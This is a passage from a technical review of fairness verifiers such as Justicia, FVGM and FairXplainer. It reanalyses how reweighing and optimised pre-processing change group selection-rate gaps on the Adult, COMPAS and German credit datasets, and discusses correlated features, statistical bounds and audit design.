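The selection rates on this dataset are also suspiciously low. By the same estimate, when groups are defined by sex, the untreated logistic regression selects about 4% of one group and 1% of the other. If "selected" meant approved for credit, that classifier would reject at least 96% of applicants in a dataset where 70% are good risks, and would misclassify roughly two-thirds of all applicants. A trained classifier is unlikely to do this badly, so the test probably counted "bad risk" as the selected outcome, though the paper does not specify the coding.

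If so, the ratios describe how evenly the classifiers label people as bad risks, and the approval ratios look much better. For the reweighed classifier by age, approval rates would be about 97% and 100%, a ratio of 0.97, compared with 0.55 before treatment. Seven of the eight treated classifiers on German credit would then pass the four-fifths test, raising the total for treated classifiers from 3 of 24 to 10 of 24. The total for untreated classifiers would rise from 2 of 12 to 4 of 12, but the near-collapse would remain.

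On the German credit data, with sex as the protected attribute, the trees did worse on both difference measures after either method. Reweighing raised the statistical parity difference from 0.05 to 0.10 and the equalised odds difference from 0.06 to 0.16. Optimised pre-processing gave almost the same results. The ratio of the selection rates still rose slightly, from 0.35 to 0.37 with one method and 0.38 with the other. This can happen when both selection rates rise together, as they did with reweighing, from about 8% and 3% to about 16% and 6%.

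These changes are only slightly larger than chance could produce. At such rates, the 95% margin on the gap is about ±0.04 even if all 1,000 applicants count as independent test cases, and the overlap in training data makes it wider. The file's sex column is also unreliable.

### Why trees seem to do worse

The trees started closer to parity. Averaged over the six tasks for each learner, the figures are:

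| | Logistic, ratio | Tree, ratio | Logistic, difference | Tree, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Reweighing | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Optimised | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

After treatment, the trees have a higher average ratio than the logistic regressions and a similar average difference. The trees improved in fewer cases mainly because they had less room to improve.

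The size of the statistical parity difference before treatment is a better predictor of the outcome than the type of learner. Both methods reduced the difference in all eight of the 12 tasks where it started at 0.09 or more, and these tasks included both trees and logistic regressions. In the other four tasks it started at 0.05 or less, and it grew in seven of the eight combinations of task and method. Three of those four tasks used trees.

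Part of this is probably chance. The difference between the highest and lowest rates can't be negative, so if a classifier's difference happens to be 0.02, retraining is more likely to raise it than lower it. But chance in the test data can't explain the tree on COMPAS by sex, whose difference rose from 0.02 to 0.09 and 0.18, because the margin of error with a file of five to seven thousand people is only about ±0.03.

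The methods may have overcorrected that tree. Both respond to the label gap in the data, whether or not the classifier would have reproduced it. The label gap by sex on COMPAS is about 0.135, but the untreated tree had a prediction gap of only 0.02. A correction sized for the larger gap could make the tree favour the other group. Justicia's measures give the size of a gap but not its direction, so this remains a conjecture until someone reports the rate for each group.

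Trees are particularly prone to sudden changes of this kind because a tree gives everyone in a leaf, the endpoint of a series of tests, the same decision. Without weights, a leaf accepts people if more than half of its training cases have the favourable label. With the Adult weights by sex, the threshold is 28% for a leaf containing only women and 58% for a leaf containing only men. If 33% of the people in an all-women leaf have high incomes, reweighing changes the decision for everyone in it from rejection to acceptance. A logistic regression gives people different scores, so a similar shift changes decisions only for those near the cut-off.

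This may also matter for optimised pre-processing. Its original experiments used random forests but no single trees. A random forest smooths out such jumps by averaging, so those experiments are a poor guide to how a single tree will behave.

Another possible explanation is that the trees fitted the training data so closely that the weights had little effect. This could explain the COMPAS results by race, where no measure moved by more than 0.04 under either method. It can't explain the results for the trees whose ratios changed by 0.16 or more.

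Some of the change in the results might come from the verifier. Trees often test the same feature at several thresholds, and Ghosh and colleagues don't report whether they added the clauses that link such tests. The logistic regression results have a different weakness, because Justicia checks a simplified version of the model.

### Comparison with counted results

The Adult results by sex resemble those of Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver, who counted decisions on test sets. The untreated tree's equalised odds difference of 0.47 is close to the true positive rate gap of 0.45 that they found. In both studies, reweighing and optimised pre-processing removed most of the gap.

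Hu and colleagues' logistic regression started with a much smaller gap, and reweighing widened it. Ghosh and colleagues probably also used the reduced set of features. If so, a developer who uses all of Adult's columns should expect a smaller starting gap and a smaller gain.

For race on COMPAS, reweighing hardly helped the logistic regression: the selection-rate gap fell from 0.39 to 0.33, and the ratio rose from 0.34 to 0.36. Hu and colleagues also found a modest reduction. Optimised pre-processing did better in the Justicia test, cutting the gap to 0.21, but the ratio was still only 0.47.

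But the starting gap of 0.39 is nearly twice Hu and colleagues' 0.20 and about three times the label gap by race. Either the classifier or the verifier may have exaggerated the recorded difference. Counting the same classifier's decisions on the test folds would show which, but Ghosh and colleagues don't publish that count for these tasks.

### What the test leaves out

The test has no accuracy figures, so a developer can't tell whether a treated classifier beats randomly replacing decisions, or even giving everyone the same decision. This matters most for German credit, where the estimated selection rates suggest that several classifiers gave nearly everyone the same decision.

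The results also lack standard deviations or intervals, so readers cannot directly tell how much each figure varied between the five folds. This makes smaller changes, such as the fall from 0.18 to 0.17 on COMPAS by race, hard to interpret.

Calmon and colleagues intended users to edit the features of test data too, but Ghosh and colleagues don't report whether they did this for their test folds. If they didn't, the classifier was evaluated on data unlike its training data, and the results may understate how well optimised pre-processing works.

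They also don't report whether the equalised odds figures were calculated with the original or the edited test labels, whether the test cases were weighted after reweighing, or which values of ε and the distortion limit were used. Some of these details may be in the released source code.

Ghosh and colleagues tested each treated classifier on one protected attribute at a time. In a separate test on Adult, with neither method applied, the ratio fell from about 0.9 for five racial groups to about 0.3 for 40 combinations of race, sex and age. Some fall is expected because a group's selection rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so splitting groups can widen the range of rates but not narrow it. But a drop this large means that a classifier reweighed by race alone could pass the four-fifths test for race and still fail it badly for older women of one race compared with younger men of another.

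## How far a verifier's result can be trusted

Justicia's solver does exact arithmetic, so any error in its figures comes from the inputs: the feature probabilities, the simplified classifier and the choice of population.

### Features that occur together

Justicia treats features as independent within each group. Suppose a rule accepts people who have both a degree and five years' experience, and in one group half the people have the degree and half have the experience. If degree and experience are independent, the rule selects 25% of the group. If the same people always have both, it selects 50%, and if nobody has both, it selects no one. Justicia returns 25% in all three cases because the share with a degree and the share with the experience are the same in each.

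A verifier that assumes features are independent can hide a gap between groups or exaggerate one. For example, a classifier might accept only people who have both of two features. If half of men and half of women have each feature, and the two always occur together among men but are independent among women, the true acceptance rates are 50% and 25%. The verifier calculates 25% for both groups, a ratio of 1. If 50% of men and 40% of women have each feature, and the two always occur together in both groups, the true ratio is 0.8, but the verifier calculates 0.16 ÷ 0.25 = 0.64.

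Logistic regression adds up many features, and total scores vary more when those features tend to occur together. A verifier that ignores this underestimates the spread of scores within each group, so it overstates the gap in selection rates when the cut-off lies between the two groups' averages. Suppose scores follow bell curves with averages 0.5 above and 0.5 below the cut-off. The gap is 0.38 if the standard deviation is 1, but 0.20 if it is 2. This could explain part of the suspiciously wide gap by race that Justicia found on COMPAS.

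### FVGM

A year later, Ghosh, Basu and Meel, who also created Justicia, addressed this weakness in *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models*. The paper presents FVGM, a verifier for linear classifiers such as logistic regression, which replaces the logical formula with a subset-sum problem. Each yes-or-no feature has a whole-number weight and a probability of being true, and FVGM computes how likely the weights of the true features are to add up to at least the threshold.

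One of their examples is a classifier that accepts people if P + Q + R − S ≥ 2, where P is the protected attribute. The features Q, R and S are true with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. For the group with P = 1, the other three have to contribute at least 1:

- If Q is true, the rest must contribute at least 0, which fails only if R is false and S is true. The probability of success is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85.
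- If Q is false, the rest must contribute at least 1, so R must be true and S false. The probability is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

The selection rate is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.55. For the group with P = 0, it is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. Different branches often reach the same remaining features and threshold, so FVGM stores each result and reuses it. The computation therefore grows with the number of features and the size of the weights instead of doubling with every feature.

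To account for correlations, FVGM uses a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of others. In the example, an arrow from P to Q makes Q true for 60% of one group and 30% of the other. The rates become 0.65 and 0.105, and their ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

Group-specific probabilities would also capture that arrow. The improvement over Justicia comes from arrows between ordinary features. Suppose Q and R keep their original probabilities in both groups, but everyone with Q also has R. The rates are then 0.47 and 0.28, so their ratio is 0.60.

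FVGM learns the arrows from data by adding and removing them as long as a score improves. If the search misses a link, FVGM treats the two variables as independent, which is a risk with a dataset as small as German credit. FVGM also needs a lot of computation because it tries every combination of the variables in the network, about a million for twenty variables.

### FVGM's accuracy and speed

To test the verifiers' accuracy, Ghosh and colleagues created 100 random problems for each number of features from two to five and calculated the exact disparate impact ratio for each problem. With five features and a linear support vector machine, the exact ratio averaged 0.089. FVGM's estimates averaged 0.094, while those of Justicia, FairSquare and VeriFair each averaged at least 0.233.

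Ghosh and colleagues say the other tools make errors because they ignore correlations. But the features in these problems depend only on the protected attribute, so they are independent within each group. The test therefore shows that FVGM captures proxies, but not how well it handles features that are correlated within a group. FairSquare and VeriFair accept population models with correlated features, as in the tests by Bastani and colleagues, so their errors here probably come from the population model they were given, as in the insurance example.

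The speed test used 100 problems for each type of classifier, drawn from five real datasets, with a limit of 900 seconds. FVGM solved all of them, 10 to 100 times faster than the other tools. VeriFair solved more than 90, and FairSquare at most 5. Justicia timed out on about 20, although it had never taken more than a second in its earlier comparison with FairSquare and VeriFair. A likely reason is that classifiers with many features produce long formulas.

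### Do the two verifiers agree about the two methods?

Ghosh and colleagues also ran FVGM on reweighing and optimised pre-processing, but published only the changes from the untreated classifier. The table shows these alongside the changes in Justicia's logistic regression results. An increase in the ratio or a decrease in either of the other measures is an improvement.

| Task | Method | Ratio, Justicia | Ratio, FVGM | Parity difference, Justicia | Parity difference, FVGM | Equalised odds, Justicia | Equalised odds, FVGM |
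|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | Reweighing | +0.62 | +0.53 | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| | Optimised | +0.36 | +0.57 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Adult, sex | Reweighing | +0.58 | +0.96 | −0.12 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.08 |
| | Optimised | +0.59 | +0.43 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.24 | +0.03 |
| COMPAS, race | Reweighing | +0.02 | +0.13 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| | Optimised | +0.13 | +0.15 | −0.18 | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
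| COMPAS, sex | Reweighing | +0.32 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| | Optimised | +0.26 | +0.09 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| German, age | Reweighing | 0.00 | +0.52 | −0.42 | −0.52 | −0.61 | −0.47 |
| | Optimised | +0.31 | +0.53 | −0.33 | −0.53 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| German, sex | Reweighing | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.06 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| | Optimised | −0.10 | −0.12 | +0.04 | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.07 |

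The verifiers agree on the direction of 31 of the 36 changes. Three of the five exceptions concern reweighing on German credit by sex, where fairness improved slightly according to Justicia and got worse according to FVGM. The verifiers agree much less on the sizes of the changes. On COMPAS by sex, for example, Justicia's reductions in the parity difference are more than three times as large as FVGM's.

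The disagreement in size could come from the correlations, the rounding or the training of new classifiers. The published figures can't separate these causes, but running both verifiers on the same trained classifier would. FVGM's results also don't cover decision trees, where Justicia found most of the failures.

Neither verifier resolves the doubts about the German credit results with age as the protected attribute. According to FVGM, both methods cut the parity difference by more than 0.5, so the untreated gap must have been at least that large. The label gap in AIF360's training sample was only 0.12. Ghosh and colleagues again report no accuracy, so most of the gain could come from classifiers that give almost everyone the same prediction.

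FVGM also measured a causal gap, which is the difference between groups that remains when every group is given the most favoured group's distribution for certain features. In all 12 rows, this gap changed by almost exactly as much as the ordinary parity difference. The gains therefore probably came from reducing the classifier's direct use of the protected attribute. A developer who leaves that attribute out of the classifier may see smaller gains.

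### The finite-sample guarantee

A verifier's probabilities come from a sample. Ghosh and colleagues state that, with enough samples, Justicia's results satisfy

estimated difference ≤ 2 × ε₀ × true difference

with probability 1 − δ, where ε₀ is a number of at least 1 that the user chooses. The appendix gives the same bound without the factor 2.

When the true difference is zero, the right-hand side of the bound is zero for any ε₀, so the bound holds only if the estimate is also exactly zero. Suppose a classifier accepts half of each group. If the verifier estimates the two acceptance rates from 100 people per group, the estimates differ, and the bound fails, in 94% of samples. With 1,000 people per group, it fails in 98%.

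The proof shows that neither group's estimated rate is likely to be much too high, then subtracts one rate from the other. But underestimating the lower rate also increases the difference, and the proof doesn't limit how large that underestimate can be. With true rates of 0.5 and 0.4 and ε₀ = 1.1, the proof allows estimates of 0.55 and 0.30, whose difference of 0.25 exceeds the stated bound of 2 × 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.22.

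The theorem behind the bound has a problem too, because its sample size does not depend on how rare acceptance is. If a classifier accepts one person in 10,000 and the sample has 1,000 people, about 10% of samples contain an accepted person. In those samples, the estimated acceptance rate is at least ten times too high.

A developer who wants to certify a classifier as fair needs to know how far the verifier can understate a gap. Even a correct bound of this form would be of little use for that, because it would only limit how far the verifier can overstate one.

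A valid guarantee needs a two-sided interval for each group's rate. With G groups and n(a) people sampled from group a, Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin

e(a) = √( ln(2G ÷ δ) ÷ (2 × n(a)) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every group's true rate is within its margin of the counted rate r(a). The true difference is then

- at most the highest r(a) + e(a) minus the lowest r(a) − e(a)
- at least the highest r(a) − e(a) minus the lowest r(a) + e(a), or 0 if this is negative.

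The true ratio is at least the lowest r(a) − e(a) divided by the highest r(a) + e(a).

On the Adult test set of 14,653 people, with δ = 0.05, the margins are 0.021 for women and 0.015 for men. A counted gap of 0.01 therefore means a true gap between 0 and about 0.05, and a counted gap of 0.16 means one between 0.12 and 0.20. Exact binomial intervals would be narrower, especially for rates near 0 or 1.

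These margins apply to selection rates found by counting decisions. A verifier instead calculates the rate from an estimated probability for each feature, and each estimate adds error. Changing one feature's probability by e changes the calculated rate by at most e, so with m features the rate can be off by up to m × e. The bound must also hold for all the features at once, so G in the logarithm becomes G × m. With ten features, the provable margin for women on Adult is 0.26, about twelve times the margin from counting. The actual error is usually much smaller. Because the provable margin is wider and also assumes independent features, a developer who needs a proven bound is better off counting decisions.

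### Rounded weights and binned features

Both verifiers check a simplified copy of a linear classifier. For FVGM, Ghosh and colleagues try dividing each numerical feature into up to ten intervals and multiplying the weights by up to 100 before rounding them to whole numbers. They keep the settings that bring the copy closest to the original classifier on validation data.

With a multiplier of 100, rounding changes each weight by at most 0.005. If ten features count towards a person's score, rounding their weights and the threshold can change the gap between score and threshold by at most 0.055, so only people whose scores are that close to the threshold can get a different decision.

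Binning usually matters more. The earlier income feature has a weight of 0.8, so splitting it into four equal intervals can move a score by about 0.1, and ten intervals by about 0.04. These shifts add up across features. A developer can count the people whose scores are within the combined shift of the cut-off. If their share is larger than the claimed gain, the verified figures aren't enough to tell whether the gain is real.

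High overall agreement between the copy and the original can hide a difference in one group's selection rate, so the developer should compare the two selection rates within each group. If the copy and the original disagree on 2% of decisions on Adult, and all the disagreements affect women and go in the same direction, the selection rate for women differs by six points.

Binning also creates dependent features, since each person belongs to exactly one interval. Suppose four income intervals have weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, each contains a quarter of the group, and the threshold is 0.7. The classifier selects 25% of the group. A verifier that treats the four variables as independent also counts impossible people who are in two or more intervals at once, and returns about 30%. Justicia can exclude them with extra clauses, and FVGM can exclude them through its network if its search finds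 the links between the intervals.

### A different population

Suppose an insurer uses the health insurance tree in a region where 30% of people over 40 pass the fitness test, compared with 1% in the original population. The tree then selects 0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.18 = 42% of people over 40. If nothing changes for younger people, the ratio rises from 0.26 to 0.59. Both ratios are correct for their own populations, even though the tree is the same.

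*P2NIA* (2025) analyses audits in which the auditor can only query the model. An auditor with imperfect knowledge of the real population can get a biased fairness estimate, and the bias can grow linearly with the statistical distance between the assumed and real populations. For example, if the assumed population of each group differs from the real one by 0.05 in total variation distance, each selection rate can be off by at most 0.05, and the gap between two groups' rates by at most 0.10.

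The feature probabilities in the Justicia test came from the same files as the training data, so the German credit results describe a bank's customers in the 1970s, and the Adult results describe the US in 1994. A lender should estimate the probabilities from its own recent applicants, including those it rejected, and repeat the check when the applicants change.

### One model or a procedure

A verifier checks one trained classifier, but the claim that reweighing helps is about a procedure that produces a different classifier each time the data, the split or the random seed changes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) points out that many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features. Such models can also have different gaps between groups, so a certificate for one doesn't apply to the others.

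*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the owner changes the model after an audit of statistical parity. A developer who retrains every month also changes the model after it is audited.

Testing the procedure means verifying many retrained classifiers:

1. Fix the learner, features, settings, protected attribute and main measure.
2. Set aside a part of the data for estimating the population model, with separate probabilities for each group.
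3. Draw 59 random resamples of the remaining data. On each, train an untreated and a treated classifier. For optimised pre-processing, also draw new random edits.
4. Verify both classifiers in each pair with the same population model.
5. Record the change in the gap, the change in each group's selection rate and the change in counted accuracy.
6. Repeat with a different part set aside, because an error in the population model affects every pair.

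If a method reduced the gap in only 95% of retrainings, the probability that it would do so 59 times in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. After 59 successes in a row, a verifier can therefore be 95% confident that the method reduces the gap in at least 95% of retrainings on this dataset. After 20 successes in 20 attempts, the verifier can be 95% confident only that it does so in at least 86%.

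The five folds in the Justicia test are a small version of this experiment, but Ghosh and colleagues published only one figure per task. Their attack experiment comes closer to the full design. They added between 1 and 160 deliberately corrupted records to a training set and used FVGM to track the fairness of the resulting classifiers. The Python library by Ghosh, Basu and Meel contains both verifiers, so the software for a larger test already exists. At about a second per logistic regression, Justicia would take a few minutes to check 59 pairs.

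### Tracing a gap to its features

A verifier measures the gap in selection rates between groups but does not explain it. *How Biased are Your Features?* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2022) divides the gap among the features with a tool called FairXplainer. A yes-or-no decision with selection rate p has variance p × (1 − p), so dividing the variance by 1 − p gives p. The gap between two groups is therefore a difference between two scaled variances. FairXplainer splits each scaled variance into parts due to single features and pairs of features, and the difference between the two groups' matching parts is the influence of that feature or pair.

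In a new sample from the insurance example, the tree selects 69.5% of younger people and 16.5% of older people, a gap of 0.53. Fitness contributes 0.355 to this gap, income 0.098 and their combination 0.055, which add up to nearly all of it. Lowering the income threshold for less fit people from 0.69 to 0.55 brings the rates to 70.7% and 70.6%. Fitness still contributes almost as much as before (0.322), but income now contributes −0.388, which offsets it.

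For a logistic regression on COMPAS, the gap by race was 0.174. The number of prior offences contributed 0.1 of this and race itself contributed nothing, so deleting the race column would have done little to reduce the gap.

Ghosh and colleagues ran FairXplainer on classifiers corrected with Kamiran and Calders' pre-processing, and report that it detects the effect of the correction and the tensions between features. Comparing FairXplainer's results with and without reweighing would test whether reweighing mainly reduces the influence of columns that predict the label only through the group.

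FairXplainer's feature influences are estimates, and their sum can differ from the actual gap. With pairs of features included, the median error on Adult was 0.011 for logistic regression but 0.081 for decision trees. Justicia measured gaps of only 0.05 for reweighed trees on that dataset, so FairXplainer may be too coarse to explain the gap that remains after reweighing.

### Neural networks

The neural networks in FairSquare's original tests had at most two hidden units. Vidal and Ferry's survey includes a 2025 method by Boetius and colleagues that calculates bounds on group fairness for larger networks. It uses branch and bound, which divides the space of possible people into regions, bounds the network's output in each, and splits any region where the result is unclear. Like Justicia, it needs a population model. Nobody appears to have applied it to networks trained on reweighed or edited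 data.

Most certification of neural networks concerns individual fairness, which requires that two people who differ only in the protected attribute get the same decision. According to *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025), Fairify translates a trained network into a logical problem, then either proves that no two such people get different decisions or returns a pair who do. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) aims to guarantee individual fairness through training, and *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to repair a network.

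A certificate of individual fairness can't confirm a gain from reweighing. The insurance tree doesn't use age, so two people who differ only in age always get the same decision, and the tree would pass despite its ratio of 0.26. There are no known tests of these three tools on networks trained with either pre-processing method. Such tests would still be useful for checking whether a reweighed network that takes sex as an input treats applicants differently when they differ only in sex.

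### Black-box audits

Some recent audits need only the model's answers, so they avoid converting the classifier into a formula. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which covers language models that score texts, aims to estimate the difference in AUC between groups to within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ, using as few queries as possible. Justicia's guarantee lacks this two-sided form, which still makes sense when the true gap is zero. But a classifier can have equal AUCs across groups and very unequal selection rates.

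*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) is closer to what a developer would need. It compares the model's behaviour across several groups and gives guarantees that hold for any population distribution. It also proves a lower bound on the number of queries needed, which depends on the required precision and a measure of how complex the comparisons between groups are.

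Neither audit is known to have compared a classifier before and after pre-processing, though a reweighed classifier would need no special treatment. Optimised pre-processing is harder to audit this way because its random edits can change the answer from one query to the next. *Audit Me If You Can* assumes a fixed score for each input, so an auditor would have to either query the classifier several times for each person and estimate the probability of acceptance, or fix the random edits before the audit and certify only that version.
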